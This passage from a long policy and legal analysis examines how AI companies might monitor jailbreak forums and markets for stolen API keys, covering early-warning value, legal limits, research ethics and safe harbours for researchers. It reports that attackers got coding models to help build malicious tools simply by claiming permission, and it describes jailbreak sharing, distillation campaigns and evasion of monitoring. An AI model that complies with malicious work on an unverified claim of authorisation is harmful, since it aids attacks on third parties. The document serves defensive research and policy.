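Trim's guide comes closest to an early warning. It appeared at least 82 days before the scanner was finished, but nobody has shown that Anthropic read it or that anyone later used the scanner to attack at scale. Tay's attackers also organised in public, but they shared the crucial details too late to give useful warning.

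### How large is the blind spot?

Some attackers never visit a jailbreak forum because they don't need a jailbreak. The best evidence for this comes from Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence arm, which collected records of prompts that attackers had typed into AI coding tools and left on their own computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that none of the records contained a sophisticated technique for tricking the model. Attackers usually just said they had permission to do what they were asking for, and the model complied.

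Searching the forums or checking the company's traffic for a known jailbreak would turn up nothing about these attackers. The company would have to recognise the malicious work directly. Even when a model refused, it sometimes made little difference. One attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the work, and another met resistance only after the model had helped build the tools for an attack.

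Novices in these records produced malware that worked but did little, while skilled attackers built far more capable tools. Forum monitoring may miss the skilled attackers, who can do the most damage, because they are the least likely to need a stranger's advice. They may still buy stolen accounts, however.

The Talos findings have their own bias, because people who leave their prompts where a security company can collect them are probably more careless than average. Biasini doesn't say how many records there were, so "most" can't be turned into a percentage. Some of the activity was research into software flaws for bug bounties, which can be legal. Cisco sells protection for AI applications, so it benefits when people believe the models' own safeguards are weak.

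States and large companies have even less reason to advertise. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic involved far more requests than any known forum attack, and the laboratories behind them could plan them internally. The resellers who supplied the accounts needed customers, so forum monitoring might have uncovered the supply of accounts but not the buyers' plans for them.

No one has published enough data to estimate what share of attacks on AI systems leaves an early trace on a forum. Among software flaws from 2015 and 2016, 17% were mentioned on the dark web. That figure is probably a little low because it leaves out discussions that didn't give the flaw's identifying number, but it also counts mentions that came after the attack. For AI, a reasonable guess is that forums give early warning of a minority of serious attacks, and work best for jailbreaks that hobbyists share and access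 that criminals sell.

### How groups react to being watched

Members of a watched group can move somewhere more private. After Reddit banned its jailbreaking forum in December 2025, some members moved to Discord, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Studies of other banned communities give some idea of what to expect.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both lost active users and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studied the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, which several technology companies tried to force offline in 2022. The site had outages for several weeks and some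 of its activity moved to Telegram, but then most of its users came back.

Jailbreakers differ from both of these groups. Many do it for fun, and some of those will stop when it becomes inconvenient. If the pattern holds, the group that remains will be smaller, more committed and harder for outsiders to monitor. Closing a forum therefore reduces the number of casual attackers but deprives defenders of a source of information. A company that can patch quickly may be better off if a busy public forum stays open.

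People can also stay on the same forums and keep their best methods to themselves, as those who shared the "Anarchy" prompts tried to do in 2023. Rapid response makes this more likely, because if a jailbreak stops working two days after publication, people who want to keep using it have a reason not to publish it. A company that gets better at using forum posts should therefore expect to find fewer useful ones.

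Acting on a warning can also expose its source. If a company blocks a prompt within hours of someone posting it to a group of 30 people, the members can guess that somebody is passing on their messages. The company can make this less obvious by including the fix in a larger update or by waiting, but waiting leaves its users at risk.

The third possible reaction is to post false claims. Sabottke and colleagues simulated people flooding Twitter with fake reports to confuse their classifier. Random fake tweets did little harm, and even a million of them did not push the share of correct alerts below 50%. Fakes that imitated the wording of real reports reduced it to 30%. When the fake accounts also looked realistic, 300,000 tweets reduced it to about 20%.

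The researchers got some protection, without making the classifier less accurate, by relying only on the 20% of users whose past tweets had been most informative. But they warn that an attacker could hijack those trusted accounts. Almukaynizi ran similar simulations with the dark-web model and found only a very limited effect.

Both studies assume that an attacker can add messages but can't remove anyone else's, which is reasonable for Twitter. But a crime forum administrator who knows that outsiders are reading can delete honest posts as well as add false ones, so a monitoring team should save copies of posts as it goes and compare several forums.

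### Why successes are hard to count

If a company finds a jailbreak on a forum and blocks it the next day, and no attack follows, the warning may have prevented one. It's also possible that nobody was going to use the jailbreak, or that the people who posted it moved on to another company's model. Outsiders can't tell which, and often the company can't either.

Vendors have little reason to find out how much they miss. They can publish a report when they find something, but they seldom hear about what they missed, and their customers don't seem to press them. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, for which the leading vendors usually charged $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The buyers mostly judged it informally, by whether it saved their analysts time. They cared about false alarms but didn't mention missed threats when they discussed accuracy.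 One buyer, at an oil and gas company, said contacts elsewhere in the industry often had the information before the paid providers did.

An AI company can check whether a warning helped more easily than most buyers can, because blocked prompts also leave a record. If 200 accounts try the Monday jailbreak in the week after the patch and all of them fail, the company has good evidence that the warning stopped an attack. If nobody tries it, the warning probably made little difference, unless the attackers had heard about the patch. Tavabi and colleagues' results are another reason to keep these records, since it is much easier to forecast from blocked attempts than from the few attacks that succeed.

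The company can measure its misses in a similar way. It takes every attack it confirmed in its own traffic over a year and searches its saved forum posts for an earlier trace. If it confirmed 40 attacks and six had been visible on a forum beforehand, forums could have warned it of 15% at most. It then checks how many of the six its analysts or vendors reported at the time. If they reported only two, better analysis of the same posts could have tripled the warnings. If they reported all six, the company would need new sources to do better. This method leaves out attacks the company never noticed, and it works only if somebody records the date of every warning when it arrives, including false alarms.

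## What does the law allow, forbid and require?

A company that wants to know how many attacks its forum monitoring missed has to keep a year or more of other people's messages. In the United States, the legal risk depends mostly on how the company got those messages and what its analysts did in return. In the EU and the UK, the risk also depends on what the company does with information about the people who wrote them.

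The most detailed American guidance is the Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), written for security staff who collect information from crime forums. It does not bind courts and covers only federal criminal law, so a company that follows it can still lose a civil suit or break state or foreign law. It also predates the main rulings on computer access.

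### Reading public posts

The US Department of Justice sees "practically no risk" of federal prosecution for someone who reads and saves openly posted messages without replying, even on a crime forum. Forums that trade in child abuse images are an exception, because opening such material can be a crime. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both target unauthorised access, so reading a public page is not normally an offence under either.

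Saving the posts is subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in amended form. A username is usually personal data if it could realistically be connected to a person. An AI company can often make that connection, because the same name or email address may appear on a customer account with a payment card. The GDPR can also apply to an American company, for example if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU.

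Nobody is going to ask forum members for consent, so a company would normally rely on its "legitimate interests". This legal ground has three conditions:

1. The interest must be real and lawful. The GDPR's preamble gives network and information security as an example, which fits stolen keys well. It fits jailbreaks less neatly, since a jailbreak usually leaves the company's network intact.
2. The company must need the data. To block a jailbreak, it needs the prompt and the date but usually not the author's name.
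3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. Their reasonable expectations count, so a post on an open board is easier to justify keeping than a message to 30 people.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a company skip the third condition when the processing is necessary to prevent or detect crime. This exemption helps a company look for stolen keys but doesn't help much with monitoring hobbyists, because jailbreaking a chatbot is generally a breach of the company's terms rather than a crime.

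Crime forums are harder to monitor lawfully because Article 10 of the GDPR allows a private company to process data about criminal offences only if EU or national law authorises it. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 expressly covers alleged offences and permits processing, under certain conditions, when necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts. In the EU, a company has to look for similar permission country by country.

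Posts may also reveal somebody's politics, health or sexuality. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, with an exception for facts that people have clearly made public about themselves. The exception doesn't cover gossip about other people, and it is doubtful whether it covers posts in a closed group. The simplest course is to delete such material when it is unrelated to an attack.

Following individual posters is harder to justify than collecting prompts. A few dozen prolific accounts can be worth following, as the 2023 study of jailbreak sharing suggested, but keeping a file on each one is profiling, and the people who run the accounts have a right to object. The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing a chatbot account probably isn't serious enough for most hobbyists, but it could be for a developer whose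 business depends on it. A person should therefore review any ban based on a forum profile.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. A company could keep prompts and dates for a year, which is enough to measure its misses, and delete most usernames after a few weeks. It would then need a specific reason to keep any username longer.

### Automated scraping

The main US criminal law on computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant did not violate the Act when he used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money. His purpose was improper, but he was entitled to use the database. The following year, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the federal appeals court for the western states held that scraping public profiles is probably not access "without authorization". Jenner &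 Block's *Data Scraping* describes this as good news for companies that scrape public information.

hiQ still lost in the end. The trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case closed with an agreed order that stops hiQ from scraping the site. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* stresses that this outcome left the appeal court's reading of the Act untouched. The firm used to represent hiQ, but the point is sound. Scraping a public page is unlikely to be a federal crime, but the platform may still be able to sue for breach of contract.

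Whether a platform's terms bind a scraper may depend on whether the scraper has an account. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. But in September 2026 another federal judge in California found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, in a case that involves 100,000 alleged visits by bots. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic had wanted a federal court to hear the claims. The ruling decided where the case will go, not whether Anthropic is liable, but it is still a warning to any AI company whose monitoring software reads Reddit without a licence.

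Platforms have also tried copyright law, with mixed results. Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells the results of automated Google searches. In July 2026 the judge ruled that scraping public search results isn't copyright circumvention just because Google blocks scrapers (Southern, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, 2026). She dismissed the rest of the suit on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). But a federal judge in Manhattan has let Reddit proceed with most of a similar suit, which accuses SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity of taking Reddit posts from Google's results (MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). A monitoring team that gets Reddit posts through a search scraper may therefore be drawn into a legal dispute.

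European regulators have written mostly about scraping to train AI models. The Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that scraping by private organisations is almost always illegal, partly because a purely commercial interest can't be legitimate. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that view of commercial interests later the same year. France's regulator, the CNIL, was more permissive in 2025. It accepts that legitimate interests can justify scraping if the developer defines in advance what to collect, deletes irrelevant personal data and avoids sites that clearly object through technical signals. The UK's regulator also accepts legitimate interests as a possible ground.

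Monitoring should be easier than training to defend under these tests, because a team can limit itself to a few forums and search terms. EU copyright law allows automated analysis of works that a company can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. The UK exception covers only non-commercial research.

### Joining under a false name and asking questions

Using an invented identity is not in itself a federal crime. The Department of Justice advises analysts not to impersonate a real person without permission or claim to be an official, and to use login details issued by the forum's operators. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may be violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

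The law is less clear when an analyst joins a forum whose rules ban researchers. The 2020 guidance warns that entering a forum against its policies could raise questions under the Act. *Van Buren* probably makes prosecution less likely, but the Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can make access unauthorised or only a technical barrier can. Since 2022, the department's charging policy has told prosecutors that using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them isn't enough for a charge.

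Under the EU directive, countries must criminalise access gained by getting past a security measure. Whether lying to a moderator counts depends on the country. In the UK, the test is whether the person who controls access consented, and it's uncertain how far consent counts if it was obtained with a false story. In December 2025, the government said it was looking at adding a defence for security researchers to the Computer Misuse Act, which had no such defence at the time.

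Once inside a forum, an analyst can ask general questions, such as "Which models do these keys work for?" The Department of Justice considers the legal risk of such questions marginal. Asking "Can you get me a key from this company?" is riskier because it may be a request to commit a crime. Helping other members is riskier still. An analyst who fixes a member's malware, knowing what it is for, could be guilty of aiding the attack. An agreement to break into a computer can be a conspiracy even if nobody carries it out. The department therefore tells analysts to give forum members no true or useful information that could advance a crime. It also recommends written rules of engagement and detailed records, because investigators may not be able to tell an analyst from a criminal.

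Under the GDPR, a company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person it concerns can delay telling that person if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The regulation has no equivalent exception for data collected directly from the person, although national laws can create one. An undercover analyst who questions a seller may therefore need an exemption in national law that a silent reader doesn't. UK law has an exemption where giving notice would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime.

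### Buying a jailbreak

The American guidance discusses buying software flaws and malware to study them, which is not generally illegal without criminal intent. It does not mention jailbreaks, but buying a prompt that the company tests only on its own model should be at least as legally safe. UK and EU laws on hacking tools also depend largely on what the buyer intends to do with them.

The bigger risk is that the money goes to someone under sanctions. American sanctions forbid payments to listed people and organisations, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties even if the buyer did not know who the seller was. The UK has had a similar rule since 2022. EU sanctions usually protect a buyer who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that the payment would break them. A buyer who knows the seller only by a pseudonym on a Russian-language forum can take little reassurance from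 any of these rules.

A company can reduce the danger by checking the seller's payment address against sanctions lists and consulting the authorities before paying. But a seller with no traceable identity may pass every check. The company may do better to offer a bounty through a programme that verifies who it pays.

### Buying stolen keys or data

Federal prosecutors have not typically charged people for buying back their own stolen data. The Department of Justice treats a security firm the same way if it acts with the owner's permission. A stolen access key doesn't fit this practice perfectly, because the AI company issued it but a customer was meant to keep it secret. The company can't ask the right customer for permission until it knows whose key it is, which may require buying the key. It could solve this by asking for permission in its standard contract.

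Sellers also mix stolen data from different victims. If a batch contains another company's keys, the Department of Justice advises the buyer to set them aside without using them and promptly contact the police or the owner. A buyer who knew about the other keys beforehand is in a weaker legal position, especially if the purchase includes trade secrets. Demanding anything from the owner in exchange for returning the keys could look like extortion.

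In the UK, it is an offence to knowingly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it, but there is a defence if obtaining the data was necessary to prevent or detect crime. Germany punishes people who acquire stolen data to enrich themselves or harm someone else. A company that buys stolen keys only to cancel them should be able to show that it had neither aim, though recording its purpose before paying would be wise.

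### Entering someone else's system

None of these legal systems lets a company break into a criminal's server, even if the criminal attacked first. In the US, doing so is the clearest kind of violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and *Van Buren* doesn't help the company because it had no right to access the server. The UK offence requires neither damage nor a bad motive. The EU directive lets countries exclude minor cases, but a company would be unwise to rely on that.

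The rule also covers small steps that an analyst might not think of as hacking. Trying a key that belongs to a rival's customer, just to see whether it works, is probably unauthorised access. The company can test its own keys on its own service, or cancel them without testing.

### What developers have to do

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an official instruction to read forums. Under Measure 3.5, developers of the most advanced models commit to monitoring them after release. The text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), gives 11 examples of how to do this, including bug bounties, collecting end-user feedback, and monitoring "software repositories, known malware, public forums, and/or social media for patterns of use".

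Developers who have signed must take these examples into account but don't have to use every one. A signatory that never looked at a public forum could still comply if its other monitoring was good enough. The measure mentions only public forums, so it is a weak justification for joining a closed group.

The Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Article 55 of the Act legally requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't mention forums. In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot weren't on the list.

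The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

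By late November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter that urged the EU to go beyond questions and, if necessary, use fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. This is a particular problem for forum monitoring because a developer can truthfully report that it watches public forums while reading very few of them, and an official with only its written answer would have trouble telling how many it reads.

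American rules are less specific. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires companies to monitor forums, and a jailbreak post alone would not normally count as a reportable incident. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends monitoring models after release, but its guidance is voluntary.

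### Passing a warning on

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with each other or with the government. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul is blocking a longer renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

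The Act's current extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Industry groups want Congress to renew it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. Michael Daniel, who runs an intelligence-sharing association for security companies, told Roll Call that existing members had changed little but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones.

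Even a renewed Act might not cover everything an AI company wants to share. Stolen keys clearly qualify, because they give access to a computer system. But the Act defines security controls as protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon may harm none of those. The Act's definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer contract, and a company accused of illicit distillation could argue that it did only that. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need but would like Congress to add distillation attacks.

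Sharing does not become illegal if the Act lapses. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that exchanging technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns. Rivals risk breaking antitrust law when they discuss prices or agree which customers to refuse. One developer can therefore tell another that a reseller uses stolen keys, but each should decide for itself whether to ban the reseller. The same caution is needed under EU and UK competition law, and the GDPR still applies to any names in the warning.

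Companies may generally report suspected crimes to the police, and the US Department of Justice urges them to report computer crimes that are under way or about to happen. Neither the US nor the UK has a general duty to report crime, but in the UK anyone who has information that might help prevent a terrorist attack must normally disclose it. Germany requires people to report certain planned crimes, such as murder.

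Customers' conversations need more care than forum posts. American law restricts what communications providers can disclose, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the provider's own property. It isn't clear how far these rules cover chatbots. According to the preamble of the EU's GDPR, a company can report possible crimes in individual cases. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that helping the police is not, in principle, a legitimate interest for a commercial company like Meta when that help is unrelated to the company's business. An AI company should therefore collect posts to protect its own service and report the crimes it comes across, rather than build a general archive for investigators.

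### An invitation to a Telegram group

Suppose an analyst at an American AI company invented an online persona months ago, and the administrator of a closed Telegram group where members sell stolen keys now invites that persona to join. Some of the group's members live in the EU.

The analyst should speak to the company's lawyers before accepting. They can approve a written plan, check whether European law allows the company to keep data about the sellers' offences, and tell their contact at the FBI. The analyst should also use a computer not connected to the company's network. The table shows what might happen next.

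| What happens in the group | Safer response | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator asks who the new member is | Stick to the invented persona | Posing as a real person or an official |
| Members demand a working key as proof of good faith | Refuse, and leave if necessary | Supplying a key or any other useful help |
| A seller posts a screenshot showing part of a key | Ask colleagues to match it to an account and cancel the key | Trying a rival's key to see if it works |
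| A seller offers 50 keys for $200 | Take the offer to the lawyers | Asking the seller to steal particular keys |
| The seller's online shop has an easily guessed password | Tell the police | Logging in |

The company's best option is to identify the stolen key from the screenshot. It knows every key it has issued, so a few visible characters may be enough. It can then cancel the key and warn the customer without paying anyone. If the theft exposed the customer's data, the company or the customer may also have to notify a regulator, often within 72 hours under the GDPR.

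If no seller shows any part of a key, the lawyers have to decide whether buying is worth the risk. Say the company buys the 50 keys and finds that 30 are its own and 20 belong to a rival's customers. It can cancel the 30 immediately. It should store the other 20 securely without testing them and contact the rival or the police the same day. If the seller turns out to be on a sanctions list, the company could still face a civil penalty for paying the $200, although a record of its checks may reduce the penalty.

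The company can save the offers, prices and payment addresses, but it should delete the members' chat about their health or families. If the FBI asks the analyst to stay in the group and keep reporting, the lawyers need to review the arrangement again, because the analyst may then be acting for the government. In the UK, someone who maintains a relationship with a suspect to pass information secretly to the police may count as a covert human intelligence source, and the police would need formal authorisation to use them.

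## When is it right for an AI company to watch these communities?

A company that reads other people's conversations needs an ethical justification, because it can obey every law on computer access and privacy and still treat people badly. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) discusses a similar problem in universities. Scientists who study leaked databases are usually within the law because somebody else did the hacking, but the paper argues that they still need an ethical justification.

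### The case for watching

Many of the posts are public, and some of the people who write them want as many readers as possible. If a jailbreak helps someone write ransomware or build a weapon, most of the victims will never have heard of the forum. The company sells the model and is the only one that can fix it, so it can't reasonably leave others to find out how people misuse it. The US government already holds developers responsible for jailbreaks they didn't find themselves, as its order against Fable 5 showed. Anthropic says it wants to find major jailbreaks, either itself or through its partners, before malicious users do.

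*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) examines the reasons researchers give for using leaked or stolen data. One is that criminals already use the material, so defenders need it too. Thomas and colleagues accept this if the defenders can prevent harm without causing more of it. By that test, the case for watching forums depends on how much harm it prevents, and it probably gives early warning of only a minority of serious attacks. That is enough to justify reading jailbreak forums to find jailbreaks that work, but not recording everything people say there.

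### What members of a small group expect

Someone who tells 30 people on a Discord server about a new jailbreak, or about a painful divorce, doesn't expect an AI company to record it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on the setting in which people share information. Copying a remark into a different setting can wrong the speaker even if they never tried to hide it.

Thomas and colleagues reject the argument that public data can be used in any way, partly because new techniques can identify the people in it. An AI company hardly needs new techniques, since it can compare forum usernames with its customer list. *The Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded as a guide to ethics in computer security research, draws on American research rules. Under those rules, information about behaviour is private if it comes from a setting where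 people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them.

The harm done by the copying is harder to judge. *Beyond IRBs* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2021) describes a long dispute between people who count only financial losses and people who think any collection of data offends human dignity. Neither view fits this case well. A hobbyist loses no money when a company saves a joke, but may lose an account or stop joking if the company knows who made it.

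An AI company needs to see a jailbreak prompt but usually doesn't need to know who shared it. The members who shared the "Anarchy" prompts in 2023 expected secrecy, but they wanted it to avoid detection, which is a weak reason for secrecy when a method could hurt other people. Their privacy deserves more respect when they talk about anything else. A company can therefore justify copying a jailbreak from a closed group much more easily than copying the group's whole history.

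### Most members are not attackers

Most people on these forums are hobbyists, researchers or critics, and monitoring affects them as much as it affects criminals. *The Menlo Report* says researchers should not choose subjects arbitrarily by nationality or politics, or simply because they are convenient. The sale of stolen keys on Russian-language forums is a good reason for a team to read them, but not to treat every Russian-speaking customer as a suspect.

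Even experts disagree about what counts as an attack, and an analyst with a few forum posts has much less evidence than they do. At Anthropic's request, the security expert Katie Moussouris read the White House's report on the Fable 5 jailbreak. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moussouris said the model had refused to review some insecure code for security problems but had agreed to "fix this code". Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, while the government had treated it as grounds for export controls.

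A company can study methods without judging the people who post them. When a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could check the claim without compiling a file on the researcher. It examined the examples the researcher had shared and concluded that its model hadn't produced some of them. According to SecurityWeek, it also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got really dangerous answers.

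This reply fails if the company punishes people for what they post, which it can easily do by banning them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. Many of the banned accounts were probably fake, and these figures don't link any ban to a forum post. People with good cases are also more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all bans should be lower. But 42,000 mistaken bans in six months is a lot, and banning people based on forum profiles would give the company another way to make such mistakes.

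### Will honest testers stop testing?

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied existing films and other works, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues say that fear of reprisals leads researchers to choose safer topics or share their findings only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many gave up.

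Two protections have been proposed for researchers who test AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Those rules might require a researcher to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to close the researcher's account. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals afterwards.

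The protection depends on what people do, so an attacker can't get it just by claiming to be a researcher. Somebody who sells a jailbreak before reporting it has broken the rules and gets no protection. For the same reason, Longpre and colleagues don't want the company to be the only judge of good faith.

AI companies have been slow to adopt safe harbours for researchers. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope was unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). As of February 2025, Stanford HAI still found no major developer that offered researchers comprehensive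 protection. The following month, many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending each report to every affected developer.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers and exempts them from any of its terms that conflict with their research. The statement doesn't mention appeals against closed accounts, so it is closer to the legal safe harbour than the technical one. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop before it published *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

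The 7 May 2026 HackerOne record for Anthropic's main bug bounty has a blank AI safe harbour field. Under the policy, Anthropic promises not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, but it alone decides who qualifies. It also asks them to tell nobody else about a flaw until it agrees in writing. A researcher who discusses a flaw on a forum could lose the protection, and Anthropic's monitoring team might supply the evidence.

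The prospect of a ban deters honest testers more than knowing that a company reads their forum. A company could publicly promise not to use posts to punish good-faith testing, and it would benefit from keeping that promise, because it learns less from the forum if researchers are afraid to talk where it can read them.

### From attackers to critics

Technology companies have misused their investigative powers before. In 2012 Microsoft read a blogger's Hotmail messages to find out who had leaked its software. It first said its terms allowed the search, then promised in 2014 to leave such cases to the police. In 2022 ByteDance, which owned TikTok, admitted that employees had used journalists' account data to look for the source of leaks. It said the employees had broken its rules and no longer worked there.

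The worst case happened at eBay in 2019, when security staff, including members of its intelligence team, harassed a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter had annoyed senior executives. They sent the couple live insects and a funeral wreath, and travelled across the country to watch them. eBay later paid a $3 million criminal penalty, and its chief executive condemned the company's conduct.

*Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) makes a similar but much milder accusation against an AI company. Drawing on job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials, it says Anthropic monitors activists near its executives and protests near its premises, tries to predict incidents, and sometimes reports people to the police before any crime has occurred. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment from The American Prospect,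 which first published the investigation. *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* (Loupia, 2026) adds that an outside firm specialising in risk detection helped build the system. That article and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) both cover the same investigation, so neither independently confirms it.

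A company has the right to protect its staff from violence, which people do sometimes threaten. But to prepare for a protest, it needs the date, the place and perhaps the expected size, not a list of who is coming. Protecting a building is also a different job from finding jailbreaks, although the two require similar skills and sometimes similar vendors, so a company can easily assign both to the same analyst.

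A company may also be tempted to watch its rivals. Anthropic reasonably matched Moonshot's requests with Moonshot employees' public profiles to investigate a campaign against its own model, but the same work could reveal what a competitor's engineers were planning. eBay's security staff got into trouble by treating their bosses' irritation as a threat, so the most useful safeguard is probably to stop executives, lawyers and press officers from choosing whom the monitoring team looks at.

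### What research ethics would ask

University researchers normally need people's consent to study them. Under the American rules that *The Menlo Report* applies to computer research, an ethics board can waive consent if four conditions hold:

- The risk to the people studied is minimal.
- The waiver does not harm their rights or welfare.
- The research would be impracticable without it.
- Where appropriate, the researchers tell them afterwards.

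A forum monitoring team could usually meet the third condition but would struggle with the second. A criminologist who finds a jailbreak publishes a paper that names nobody, whereas a company can ban the person who posted it, refuse them a bounty or pass their name to the police.

*The Menlo Report* also weighs the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, leaving out benefits to the researcher. An AI company could therefore count preventing a ransomware attack as a benefit, but not avoiding embarrassing headlines about a rude chatbot.

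The guide addresses corporate researchers as well as academics, but it doesn't recommend a way to enforce its principles. AI companies generally have no independent board that could forbid a monitoring project, and creating one might not be enough. Of 28 works using illicit data that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, 24 didn't mention an ethics board. Boards had approved two of the other four, but only because those studies also included surveys or similar work with people.

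Boards can also be slow. Some add months to a project, though the one at Cambridge aims to answer simple requests within five working days. Even that is too long when a jailbreak file appears the day after a model's release. So a company's board would have to approve the monitoring programme's rules in advance and check afterwards how staff had applied them.

### Is a false identity justified?

A pseudonym deceives hardly anyone on a forum where everybody uses one. The deception becomes serious when an analyst pretends to share the group's aims, and more serious when the analyst spends months making friends there. Much of this is legal, but it can still betray people's trust.

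*The Menlo Report* accepts that research on crime often involves deception. Thomas and colleagues agree that people who study illegal markets may have to work covertly, because a seller who knows about the study may give false information. They also quote the British Society of Criminology, which permits covert research "where the ends might be thought to justify the means", though this standard mostly leaves open when covert monitoring is justified.

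A better test is whether an honest approach would work. In 2022 and 2023, 28 people who attacked language models agreed to discuss it with academic interviewers. A company could probably join many hobbyists' servers under its own name and ask what people had found. Some members would leave, but others would be glad that somebody was finally reading their reports. Sellers of stolen keys won't help the company that issued the keys, so a false identity is much easier to defend there if silent reading isn't enough.

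Researchers who deceive people normally have to tell them afterwards, although an ethics board can waive this if telling them would do more harm than the deception. A company can't tell a key seller about the deception without exposing its analyst. It could still publish how many covert accounts it runs each year and what kinds of groups they have joined.

### Does buying a jailbreak fund the market?

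Thomas and colleagues list paying offenders among the harms that research can cause. Buying a jailbreak can still make the trade less profitable, depending partly on what the company does next. Suppose a seller expects ten customers at $500 each, or $5,000 in total. If the company is the second buyer and releases a patch before the fourth sale, the seller makes only $1,500, including the company's $500.

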